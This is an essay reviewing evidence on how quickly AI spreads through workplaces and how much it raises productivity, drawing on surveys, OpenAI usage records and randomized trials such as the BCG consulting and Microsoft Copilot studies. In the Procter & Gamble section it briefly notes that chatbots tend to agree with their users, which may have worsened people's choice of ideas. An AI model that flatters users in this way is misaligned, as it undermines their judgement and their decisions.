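People could use chatbots on phones and web browsers they already had, without rewiring or rebuilding their workplaces, so ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of weekly users in a little over three years. By comparison, electric motors took about 36 years to provide half of the power in American factories.

That comparison makes electricity's spread look too slow relative to AI's, because it sets the number of people who use AI at all against the share of factory power that came from electricity. A factory with one motor in the basement had adopted electricity too. The proper equivalent for AI is the share of all work that people do with it or hand over to it, which is probably still small outside programming and a few companies such as Anthropic. Adding a chatbot to an unchanged job is much like using an electric motor to turn a factory's old shafts.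 The share of work done with AI may well grow as slowly as electric power did in factories, since it also depends on changes to permissions, responsibilities, procedures and how one person's work feeds into another's.

Still, there are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did. A motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and it can help clean up the data and draft the new procedures. Better models can also remove the need for some changes, as happened with the charts that Epoch AI has partly automated. But a firm that rebuilds its work around one generation of models may have to do it again a year later, so some firms will sensibly wait.

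AI is also a less settled technology than electricity was when factories were adopting it. By about 1903, engineers had the main components of a modern electricity supply, and much of the later delay was in the factories. AI models are still changing fast and still make mistakes that people have to catch. When AI disappoints a firm today, the cause could be the firm or the model, and we can't tell which from the history of the dynamo.

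David warned against using the past to predict the future. He found that electric motors' share of factory power and computers' share of business equipment had grown at almost the same rate, about 26% a year, in comparable periods. He used this to answer critics who thought computers were spreading too fast for the comparison to be relevant. But he thought such matches were probably coincidences, and that nothing guaranteed a productivity surge from computers.

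### When "it takes time" becomes an excuse

The J-curve doesn't specify when productivity growth should pick up, so believers can explain any disappointing year as part of the dip. Poor results even look like confirmation, because the model predicts them. The historical examples make this worse because they are selected for success. Economists study the long wait for electric motors because the motors eventually succeeded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list some hopes that didn't come true, including nuclear power too cheap to meter and supersonic passenger travel, and they note that fusion power has been twenty years away for sixty years. They accept that hopes for AI could also be false, in which case productivity growth would never pick up, but without a time limit it is unclear when to conclude that.

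Researchers can test the J-curve better without waiting decades. If AI's results are modest because firms haven't made complementary changes, then firms that retrain people and redesign work around AI should gain more than similar firms that only hand out accounts. David recounts that economists found this kind of pattern with computers. Firms seemed to earn surprisingly high returns on them, but most of the excess disappeared once the economists accounted for skilled staff, training and reorganisation, because the gains came from computers and these changes together. If the same comparison among firms using AI showed that redesign made no difference, the J-curve would be a poor explanation for AI's modest results so far. Researchers would need to allow for well-run firms tending both to reorganise and to do well anyway.

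The hidden investment should also leave traces, such as staff hours spent on training or rewriting procedures. If firms are spending very little on these things, unrecorded investment can't explain much of the weak productivity now or produce large gains later. Firms may not have started investing, but in that case they are not yet in the dip.

The theory implies that people should give AI harder work as they gain experience and their employers adapt. It would be weakened if the same users had access to better models for several years but kept using them for simple tasks such as writing polite letters. It would also be weakened if people with good tools, training and permission to delegate still saved almost no time.

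The theory could also be too pessimistic. If AI agents produced large gains in ordinary jobs within months, without retraining or redesign, the history of the electric motor would be a poor guide to AI, and the long wait that economists expect would be unnecessary.

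## What workplace surveys and usage records show

If AI is spreading the way electric motors and computers did, people should use it more often each year and gradually give it harder work. Gallup has asked American employees how often they use AI in their jobs since 2023. It recruits its panel by random sampling, so the answers are a reasonable guide to the whole workforce. The table combines 2023 to 2025 results from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* with August 2026 results from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

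| Share of US employees who use AI at work | 2023 | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 21% | 40% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 11% | 19% | 32% |
| Daily | – | 8% | 16% |

Frequent use has recently grown faster than overall use. In 2025, just under half of the people who used AI at work did so at least a few times a week. By August 2026, six in ten did. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used Gallup data on more than 30,000 employees, many of them surveyed more than once between 2023 and early 2026. He found that growth since 2024 came mostly from occasional users becoming frequent users, not from people trying AI for the first time. By mid-2025, about a third of occasional users were becoming frequent users from one survey to the next.

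Other surveys give somewhat different totals because they ask about different periods. The FRED Blog's 39% is the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work at least once in the previous week, a looser measure than "a few times a week". *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of workers used AI at least once a month, based on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026. Another Gallup study, with the non-profit Jobs for the Future and the Families & Workers Fund, found less use, with 28% of employees using AI at least weekly and 54% never having used it at work (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Based on the weekly figures, between about a quarter and two fifths of American workers use AI in a normal week.

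Daily AI use also varies widely by industry. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used it every day, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries that Gallup tracks, daily use was between 8% and 17%.

Frequent use can be shallow, since someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email every morning counts as a daily user. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) reports that in the spring of 2026, 51% of the people who used AI at work used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research and 39% for general help with problems. Only 16% used it for coding and 16% for automating a process. The compliance officer's stern letter and summarised regulation are typical uses.

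### What users say they gain

In both February and May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had a positive effect on their productivity. In Kemp's February survey, fewer than one in ten said it had made things worse. These results count against the premise that people find AI of little use in their own work.

But the 65% includes anyone who noticed a slight improvement, and only 17% called the effect "extremely positive". Both figures leave out employees whose employer had not adopted AI, or who didn't know whether it had. At the time, 47% of US employees said their organisation had adopted it, so about 31% of all employees reported a gain and about 8% reported an extremely positive effect. These shares are low estimates, since some people use AI at work without their employer's help and presumably benefit too.

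Gallup contrasts the 65% with the 14% of the same employees who strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organisation, up from about one in ten in February. It concludes that AI mostly makes existing ways of working more productive and seldom replaces them. That may be right, but much of the contrast arises because the 65% combines two favourable answers, while the 14% counts only the strongest one. Counting only the strongest answer to each question, employees reported large personal gains about as rarely as transformed organisations, at 17% and 14%.

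People who use AI for more kinds of work are much more likely to report that it helps. Among those who used it for one or two purposes, 45% told Gallup that it improved their productivity. The share was 66% for three or four purposes, 78% for five or six, and 90% for seven or more. The kind of work mattered less. Of the people who used AI for coding, 77% reported a gain, against 65% of those who used it for search. Kemp warns that using AI for more things may not cause the gain, because people who find it valuable look for more uses and some jobs offer more of them.

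Lazer and colleagues asked workers how many hours AI saves them. A third of all workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Another 12% used it at least monthly but did not report saving that much. Only 9% of workers said it saved them eight hours or more a week, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

These answers imply that workers, including those who never use AI, save an average of at least about 58 minutes a week. That minimum assumes the 9% saved exactly eight hours each and the other 24% who reported savings saved exactly one. Bick and colleagues' separate survey produced a fairly close estimate of a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates of time saved, which could be wrong in the same direction.

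The Northeastern survey strongly supports the idea that a minority of workers gets most of the benefit. About one AI user in five saves a day a week, and more than one in four saves less than an hour. An accurate account from someone in either group could therefore be very misleading about everyone else's experience.

Frequent users also seem to save time on particular tasks without working very differently. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a November survey in which they said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they worked with other people or how much mental effort they put in. In David's account, the office computers of the 1980s had a similar effect, as groups produced better documents but worked together much as before.

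### Why people leave available tools unused

Many people have AI tools at work but don't use them. In February 2026, Gallup asked 23,717 employees about their use of AI. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* compares the reasons given by people who never used it with those of people who used it infrequently. Both groups worked in organisations that made AI available, and people could give more than one reason.

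| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 points |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 points |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 points |

People who never use AI most often say they prefer their current way of working, but infrequent users give this reason nearly as often. The two groups also cite privacy worries at similar rates. Ethical objections and doubts about AI's usefulness distinguish people who never use it from those who use it a little.

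Only 39% of non-users said AI couldn't help with their work, so low usefulness explains at most part of non-use. That figure may understate the role of low usefulness, because people might also say "I prefer to keep doing it my way" when a tool's benefit is too small to justify learning it. Some of the 39% will be right. A hospital porter or a roofer, for example, may have very little use for a company chatbot account.

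Among the 43% who object on ethical grounds, high expectations of AI may be a reason for low use. Someone who expects AI to put millions out of work, or to flood the world with fakes, may refuse to use it because of that. Gallup's figures do not show what the objections are, so the share who reason this way could be anywhere up to the full 43%.

Pew asked a broader group, the half of US adults who never use chatbots, about five possible reasons for not using them (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don’t people use chatbots?*). Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about how companies would use their personal information for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45%, and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%. Two thirds thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year, and 5% thought it extremely or very likely.

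Many of these people are retired. Among adults aged 65 and over, 77% never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Pew's results are therefore a weak guide to workplaces. Pew's list of reasons also didn't include ethical objections, so the two rankings cannot be compared. The answer "not interested" explains little, since a person might give it because they tried a chatbot and found it useless, or because they have never seen anyone do something impressive with one.

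Employers' actions seem to matter as much as employees' beliefs. Where AI was available, 88% of employees who strongly agreed that it fitted well with their existing systems were frequent users, compared with 55% of everyone else. Among those who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use, 78% were frequent users, compared with 44% of everyone else. Makridis found that employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after he allowed for age, education and other characteristics. In August 2026, only 26% of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan.

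The history of computers suggested that firms that reorganise should gain more from AI than firms that only hand out accounts, and Makridis's results point that way. Frequent users who trusted their organisation's leaders reported considerably larger productivity gains than frequent users who didn't, and frequent use without a clear strategy was associated with more burnout. He compared the same people over time, which rules out the possibility that cheerful people give cheerful answers to everything. But the results rely on employees' own views of strategy and leadership, and someone who has just had a good month with AI may look more kindly on both. Makridis also works for Gallup, which sells advice on managing people. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but researchers without the same interest should try to repeat it.

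### Worrying about how it looks

Only 14% of the non-users in Pew's survey said fear of other people's judgement was a reason they didn't use AI, and 3% called it a major reason. But an experiment suggests that this fear affects people who already work with AI.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change the answer. The job paid $10 for about half an hour. A personnel specialist would review everyone's results, and the best 30% would get a second job at twice the pay. Almog told one randomly chosen group that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

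Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time. Workers who knew that the specialist was watching did so 26.2% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They took slightly longer over their first answers but got no more of them right, and they were no better at choosing when to follow the AI. They ignored good advice more often, which put their chances of better-paid work at some risk.

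Almog had told all the workers that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong records didn't help either. Their fears were reasonable, because when Almog later asked some of the workers to rate other people's results, they marked a person down slightly more for following the AI three more times than for getting one more answer wrong.

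The job was small and tightly controlled, and the AI system gave recommendations rather than writing text as a chatbot does. A freelancer trying to win a second contract also has more reason than most people to worry about appearances. The effect could be smaller in an ordinary office, but it could also be larger, because managers seldom have an agreed measure of a report's accuracy to weigh against a suspicion that the writer didn't do the work.

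Office workers can hide their use of AI, an option Almog's freelancers lacked. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in law, technology, the creative industries and other fields who used generative AI every week. Learning from colleagues had helped them, but they also saw removing every trace of AI from their work as a sign of professional skill, which left them with nothing to show colleagues in turn. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is. Where it happens, though, it would slow the spread of AI, as Rogers's theory predicts for innovations whose results other people can't see. For example, the compliance officer may well work beside someone who has found a much better way to check policies against a regulation but doesn't plan to mention it.

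Surveys would also understate AI use if people hide it. Almog cites research in which students under-reported their AI use, even in a university survey with nothing at stake. Gallup's 53% could therefore be too low, although its respondents answer privately online and so have less reason to be embarrassed.

### Executives and everyone else

Senior people use AI more than their staff, and they report larger gains. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 51% of leaders used it at least a few times a week in the spring of 2026, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who manage nobody. In 2023, the figures were 17%, 15% and 9%. Among users, 21% of leaders called the effect on their productivity extremely positive, compared with 13% of those without staff. In the Northeastern survey, the time people said they saved also rose steeply with seniority, education and income.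 *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) includes both AI users' reports of faster and more creative work and Gallup's observation in October that these users are more likely to have good jobs already.

Leaders use AI more than their staff partly because leaders mostly work at desks, while many of their staff drive, cook, nurse or serve customers. Across the whole workforce, leaders were about twice as likely as employees without staff to use AI frequently. In organisations that make AI available, 67% of leaders and 46% of employees without staff used it frequently in the February survey, so leaders were about one and a half times as likely to. Comparing only people with desk jobs would probably narrow the gap further.

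OpenAI's records show the reverse. *From assistance to execution* (2026), OpenAI's study of millions of ChatGPT conversations at companies that buy its business product, found that six months after a company adopted the product, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. OpenAI suggests that younger staff may be better at using AI.

Both results can be true. OpenAI compares people who already have accounts, while Gallup compares all leaders with all other staff, including people who never sit at a computer. The number of messages also doesn't measure benefit. An executive who asks for a two-page brief on a rival company might send one message and save an afternoon, while a new analyst might send twenty to fix a spreadsheet formula. The independent surveys are better evidence on time saved, because they included questions about it and their sponsors don't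 sell chatbots. But they still depend on senior people's opinion of their own productivity, and executives who have paid for an AI system may well think that it works.

How useful people find AI depends on their kind of work as well as their rank, and it changes with practice. In 2024, a large German research organisation gave 550 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026) asked administrative and scientific staff to rate its usefulness from −3 to +3.

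| Average rating of usefulness | Late 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative staff | 0.94 | 1.35 |
| Scientific staff | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Difference | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Administrators rated Copilot higher than scientists did at first, and they thought its output was better. Both groups found it most helpful for well-defined work with text and information, and of little help for networking or keeping up with their field. By spring the scientists had come to rate it higher, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even then, both groups' average ratings were only a little above 1 on a scale that went up to 3, so they found it somewhat useful.

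Schmidt and colleagues think that people were learning which tasks to give Copilot. That would fit the idea that benefits come with experience, but there are other explanations. Only 106 people answered in the first period and 90 in the second, and few answered in both, so the scientists who disliked Copilot may have stopped replying. Microsoft also updated the product eight times over those months, so the people in the spring survey may have been happier because they had a better product.

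In Gallup's results, by contrast, American employees in administrative support jobs were among the most likely to say that AI had little effect on their productivity or reduced it. The German administrators included people in areas such as payroll and financial control, so the two groups may do very different work.

### What the records measure

Surveys depend on people's memory and honesty, but AI companies have records of what people do. OpenAI measures depth of use mostly by counting tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. Newer models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a question before they answer, usually more for harder questions.

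In January 2026, OpenAI reported that heavy users of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. They used almost three times as many per message, so they asked harder questions as well as more of them. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as many per message, not counting their work in Codex.

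OpenAI presents this as a measure of the capability overhang, but it measures the difference between two groups of users, not what the models could do for the typical user. Some people use almost any product far more than others do, and a physicist and a florist on the same plan might both be getting everything they need from it. OpenAI accepts that the measure is imperfect and thinks it understates the overhang, because it leaves out people on more expensive plans.

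Comparisons between countries show how misleading such a count can be. Subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used more reasoning tokens on average than those in many richer countries. OpenAI points out that a $20 subscription takes a much larger share of income there, so subscribers are probably unusually keen. The same selection effect probably affects comparisons within rich countries too.

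The gap between companies has grown much faster than these figures suggest. Each month, OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10%, which it calls "frontier firms," with "typical firms" in the middle 10%. In January 2026, frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the ratio had reached 8.3 by June. The gap was widest in information and technology (11.7 times) and narrowest in manufacturing (5.3 times).

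Most of that change probably comes from agents. An agent that works for an hour generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question, and by June, Codex accounted for 64% of the tokens that OpenAI's business customers generated. A few people using agents can therefore raise a company's average substantially. If an agent user generates 100 times as many tokens as a chatbot user, and nobody at the typical firm uses an agent, then a firm where only about 7% of users have one would reach 8.3 times the typical firm's average.

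The gap is smaller when measured by users instead of tokens. Plugins connect an agent to a company's data and tools, and in a given week 21% of users at frontier firms used them, compared with 9% at typical firms, a ratio of 2.3. For skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for an agent, the shares were 19% and 3%. Even at frontier firms, about four in five users did not use these features in a given week, and they may have been using AI in much the same way as people elsewhere.

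The ranking also exaggerates the gap. OpenAI sorts firms by the same number it then compares, so the top group will always look impressive, and a firm that ran one enormous project in June would join it for that month. Tokens don't measure value. OpenAI concedes that a short answer can be worth a lot and a long one very little, and an agent that keeps repeating itself without making progress generates many tokens.

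AI companies' own staff use AI more heavily than any of their customers do. At OpenAI, 95% of employees use plugins every week, and at Anthropic, agents run for six hours for every hour an employee works. These staff know the tools well, have plenty of access to them and often do the kind of work that AI does best. The figures show how heavily an organisation can use AI today, but a hospital or an insurance company with the same tools might never use them as much.

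Between February and June 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and 26-fold in marketing, compared with 5-fold in engineering. The 108-fold growth almost certainly means that hardly any lawyers were using it in February. Still, a new kind of tool reached these departments within months, faster than one would expect from the history of the electric motor.

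### Underused tools or the wrong product?

OpenAI says people and institutions use AI lightly because they haven't learned to use what they have. It argues that people need the ability and incentive to use AI for real work, not just access to it. It cites a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features also reported saving more time. Its remedies are training, certificates and partnerships with governments.

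Evans blames the product and doubts that a better model would help people who can't think of anything to ask it. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for it, and he calls overall usage "a mile wide but an inch deep", though he admits that the same figures could be read more optimistically.

AI use at work is now a little more frequent than the use Evans describes, which covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, including teenagers and people who try it out of curiosity. Among Americans who use AI at work, 60% use it at least a few times a week, and 30% use it every day. Evans' point about depth of use holds up better. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that US adults most commonly use chatbots to look things up, and for most people AI is mainly a better way to search and a faster way to handle email.

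OpenAI and Evans disagree mainly about what would happen if a typical user tried to work like a heavy one. If OpenAI is right, training would show the compliance officer how to save many hours with the tools she already has. If Evans is right, she would face the same empty chat window after the training and go on using it for letters. Comparing heavy users with light users can't settle this, because the heavy users may have jobs that suit the product. OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers has the same weakness.

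Gallup's results offer some support to both sides. Employees whose managers support AI use it much more often, as OpenAI would expect. So do employees whose AI tools fit well with the systems they already use, and that fit is a feature of the product. The differences are 34 and 33 percentage points.

The growth of Codex may be the best evidence so far, and it favours Evans on one important point. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and its agents run on the same underlying models, so when lawyers and salespeople began to delegate whole tasks, it was at least partly because they had a different product, one that could open their files and do the work. But the growth also supports OpenAI's claim that the models could already do much more than most people were asking of them, because a product can only bring out abilities that the model has.

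That evidence still comes from a small group. At a typical business customer in June, 91% of weekly users did not use plugins, so most of them had not tried an agent that could access their company's data. Their current usage doesn't show how much they would use one.

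## Field experiments and the jagged frontier of AI ability

People who use AI for more kinds of work report gains more often, but surveys can't show whether the extra use is the cause. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the AI by chance, so that enthusiasts, sceptics, experts and beginners are split roughly evenly between the group that gets it and the group that doesn't. If one group then does much better, the AI is the likely cause.

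The result is still an average for particular people using one tool on particular tasks, and half of those people might have gained a great deal while the rest gained nothing. A trial that lasts a few hours can't show whether people would still be using the tool six months later, or what would happen if everyone in the company had it. Researchers also tend to pick short tasks that are easy to grade, and AI may be unusually good at those.

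### The consulting experiment

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They first measured how well each consultant worked without help, then randomly assigned them to have no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

The consultants did tasks similar to their daily work. In one exercise, they came up with a new product and planned its launch, which involved analysis, writing and persuasion. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

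The other exercise was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to combine spreadsheet figures with hints in interview notes to work out the right recommendation. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the notes, and many consultants adopted its wrong recommendation.

| Group | Correct answers on the brand case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60% |

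Using GPT-4 led about 14 more consultants in every 100 to a wrong answer, or about 24 more if they had also learned how to prompt it. Perhaps a lesson in using a tool makes people trust it more. If so, the training that OpenAI recommends to increase AI use could backfire unless it also teaches people when to doubt the answer.

The term "jagged frontier" comes from this experiment. AI does tasks inside the frontier well, but on tasks outside it, AI fails or gives a believable wrong answer. One project can include both kinds of task.

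The researchers wrote both exercises, so the brand case shows that AI can mislead experienced professionals but not how often it does so in ordinary consulting. Someone who mostly brainstorms and drafts would have gained from GPT-4, while someone who mostly looks for the detail that overturns the obvious conclusion might have done better without it. The exercises also couldn't show whether the consultants' gains would have lasted through months of client work.

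### Better ideas but weaker choices

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble had a similar result. AI helped people produce ideas but may have made them worse at choosing between them. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran one-day online workshops for the company's staff between May and July 2024 and analysed results from 791 people. Each person worked on a real problem in their part of the business, such as baby care or grooming, and the best proposals went to its leaders.

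Participants were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without an assistant that ran on GPT-4. Those with the assistant had an hour's training first, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the tool and the training. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which had involved AI.

| Way of working | Quality compared with one person without AI |
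|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 |

A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average person above about 64% of the people who worked alone without AI. One person with GPT-4 did at least as well as two people without it. AI helped pairs less, and the difference between pairs with and without it was small enough to be due to chance.

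The AI also made the proposals much longer, from about 380 words to nearly 890 for people working alone. Graders may give a fuller document a better score even if its idea is no better, so part of the quality gain may be polish. But AI also changed the content. Researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones when they worked without it, and this difference disappeared when they used it.

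Participants came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time and people with AI about 37% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random. The researchers suggest that AI users chose less well because chatbots tend to agree with their users, and because people may know an idea less well if they didn't work it out themselves. The AI users still finished with better proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with.

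Employees who regularly develop new products gained 0.43 standard deviations from working alone with AI, and those who seldom do gained 0.32. The difference is too small to show that either group benefited more. A one-day workshop couldn't show whether the gains would last.

### Who gains most

In the consulting experiment, consultants who scored in the bottom half on the initial test improved by 31% with GPT-4, and those in the top half improved by 11%.

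Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the productivity J-curve, found something similar with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in a study of customer support. One company gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. This is weaker evidence than assigning the assistant by lottery would provide, since managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first. But the study covers people doing their real jobs, and many more of them than most trials can.

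According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the study's main result was that customer service agents using AI solved about 14% more problems per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, adds that the study covered 5,179 agents, and that customers were happier and fewer agents quit. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the most skilled gained little.

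One likely reason is that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, so the best agents themselves had little to learn from it. If so, some of the gain should remain without the AI, because a new agent who has seen a good answer many times can probably give it unaided.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. An AI assistant improved agents' conversations with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. For example, a customer might have had a friendlier conversation but still not received a refund. The assistant also disrupted the work of the top agents. The AI may have helped more in the American study because the technical support calls there were relatively long and complicated.

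Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, tested people with a wider range of education than a single company would employ. They gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve online, with pay based on performance, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained substantially more. Participants then did another exercise without AI. Education still affected how well they worked unaided, and it had also affected how effectively they used the AI. The assistant therefore narrowed the gap on the first task but did not remove the underlying differences in skill.

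Other trials found that AI helps capable people more. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked participants to teach themselves a technical subject with either traditional materials or a language model. AI improved the average result. Participants' skill at getting useful answers from the AI, discarding bad ones and checking the rest predicted who would gain, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. People without that skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Diagrams of how the subject's concepts fit together made results more even.

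*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar result from Kenya, where AI was more effective for more skilled small business owners. Running a business is much less structured than answering support calls, because the owner has to decide which problem to work on and whether the AI's advice suits the business.

These results may differ because the work requires different amounts of judgement. When AI usually gives the right answer and the worker only needs to pass it on, beginners can catch up quickly. When the worker has to choose the question and spot bad answers, AI helps people who could already do that. This explanation fits most of the trials, though none of them was designed to test it, and the Procter & Gamble results don't clearly support either pattern.

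### AI in an ordinary working week

The largest workplace trial measured what people did over six months instead of how well they completed one exercise. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant they could use or ignore.

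Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, and its marketing team recruited the firms, which were presumably more interested in AI than most. But the results come from records of how long people spent in each program, rather than from anyone's opinion of the product.

Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers who received Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours compared with those who didn't. That average includes people who hardly used it, and the researchers estimate that people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31% of their email time. To get this estimate, they in effect divide the average saving by the share of workers who became regular users because they received Copilot, which works out to about 36%. This assumes that the whole saving came from regular users. If occasional users also saved time, regular users saved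 less than 3.6 hours.

The records may also exaggerate the time saved, because they count someone as working on email until 15 minutes have passed without the person opening another message. Reading ten messages in one sitting may therefore appear to take much less time than reading the same ten over a day. Copilot users did start to deal with their email in fewer, longer sittings.

Time in meetings didn't change, even though people used Copilot more in Teams, Microsoft's video meeting program, than in Outlook or Word. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on the same experiment with fewer firms, suggests that people might respond to better meetings by moving more of their work into them. Dillon and colleagues think coordination is a better explanation, because a worker can change how she reads her own email but can't shorten a meeting without persuading everyone else.

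This is a small-scale version of the electric motor story. To test for it, Dillon and colleagues compared workers according to how many of their close colleagues had Copilot. If coordination were the obstacle, workers with more Copilot-equipped colleagues should have changed their meetings more, but they didn't. The test was weak because even in the half of workers with more of these colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

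Copilot helped regular users finish documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner than the usual 12 days. They were no faster with documents they wrote alone, and they didn't complete noticeably more documents overall.

The saving on email appeared in the first month and lasted for the whole trial, which is the best evidence from these experiments that a gain can persist. About 55% of the workers who received Copilot used it each week at first, but about 37% did so in the last two months. Workers used it in 6% of weeks on average at one firm and 75% at another. The firm someone worked for explained more than twice as much of the variation in use as the person's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents.

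### From a task to a week

The Copilot trial provides enough detail to calculate how a large gain on one task becomes a small gain over an assumed 40-hour week.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the week spent on email | 11.7 ÷ 40 | 29% |
| Time regular users saved on email | 3.6 ÷ 11.7 | 31% |
| Saving over a regular user's whole week | 29% × 31% | 9% |
| Share of workers whom access made regular users | 1.3 ÷ 3.6 | 36% |
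| Average saving for everyone who received Copilot | 9% × 36% | about 3% |

In this trial, AI cut the time office workers spent on email by 31% and saved them 3% of their week. A headline could accurately report either figure.

The 3% is close to what workers report elsewhere. Ivanova (2025), writing in Fortune, describes a Danish study in which employees saved an average of 3% of their time by using chatbots. The match is partly luck, because the Danish study covered different people and tools. But we would expect a saving of a few per cent whenever AI speeds up a quarter or a third of the week and a minority of people use it regularly.

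If AI reduced everyone's email time to nothing, it would save 29% of the week, and any further savings would have to come from other work. For most people, a model that can take on a new kind of task would therefore be more useful than one that does the same task faster.

Saving time doesn't necessarily raise output by the same amount. Regular Copilot users gained nearly four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes. Microsoft's records don't capture everything they did with that time, but they didn't complete noticeably more documents. If people spent half of their saved time on something useful to their employer, a 3% time saving would raise output by only about 1.5%.

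Some of the time AI saves goes to more tasks. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California, Berkeley study in which workers who became more efficient with AI took on a wider range of work and filled the natural breaks in their day with more prompting. Such workers could produce more and still feel that AI hadn't helped them, since they would go home just as late and more tired. Fortune also cites Boston Consulting Group research on employees worn out by supervising AI tools closely.

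Mistakes can cancel much or all of the time AI saves. If AI saves a worker one hour on each of nine tasks but makes an error on the tenth that takes ten hours to undo, the worker loses an hour overall.

### Why workers can't easily see the frontier

People usually judge how hard a task is by how hard it would be for a person. This works with colleagues, because someone who can write a good market analysis can normally also read interview notes carefully, but it works badly with AI. A compliance officer might reasonably think that summarising a regulation and finding every company policy that conflicts with it require the same sort of reading. A chatbot could summarise the regulation well but miss a conflicting policy, and both answers would sound equally sure.

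The consultants who chose the wrong brand strategy on GPT-4's advice had no obvious sign that the task was beyond the frontier of its ability. Experience doesn't necessarily help, because people learn only from the mistakes they notice. The same worker may stop using AI for tasks it could mostly do because she spotted an error, and keep trusting it with tasks it can't do because she missed its errors.

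Anand and Idan's results imply that the frontier also differs between people. A question that gets a useless answer for one person may work for another who supplies better background and knows what to check. This might partly explain why some people use AI and others doing the same work don't. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that within most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it. Employers' rules and personal taste presumably matter too.

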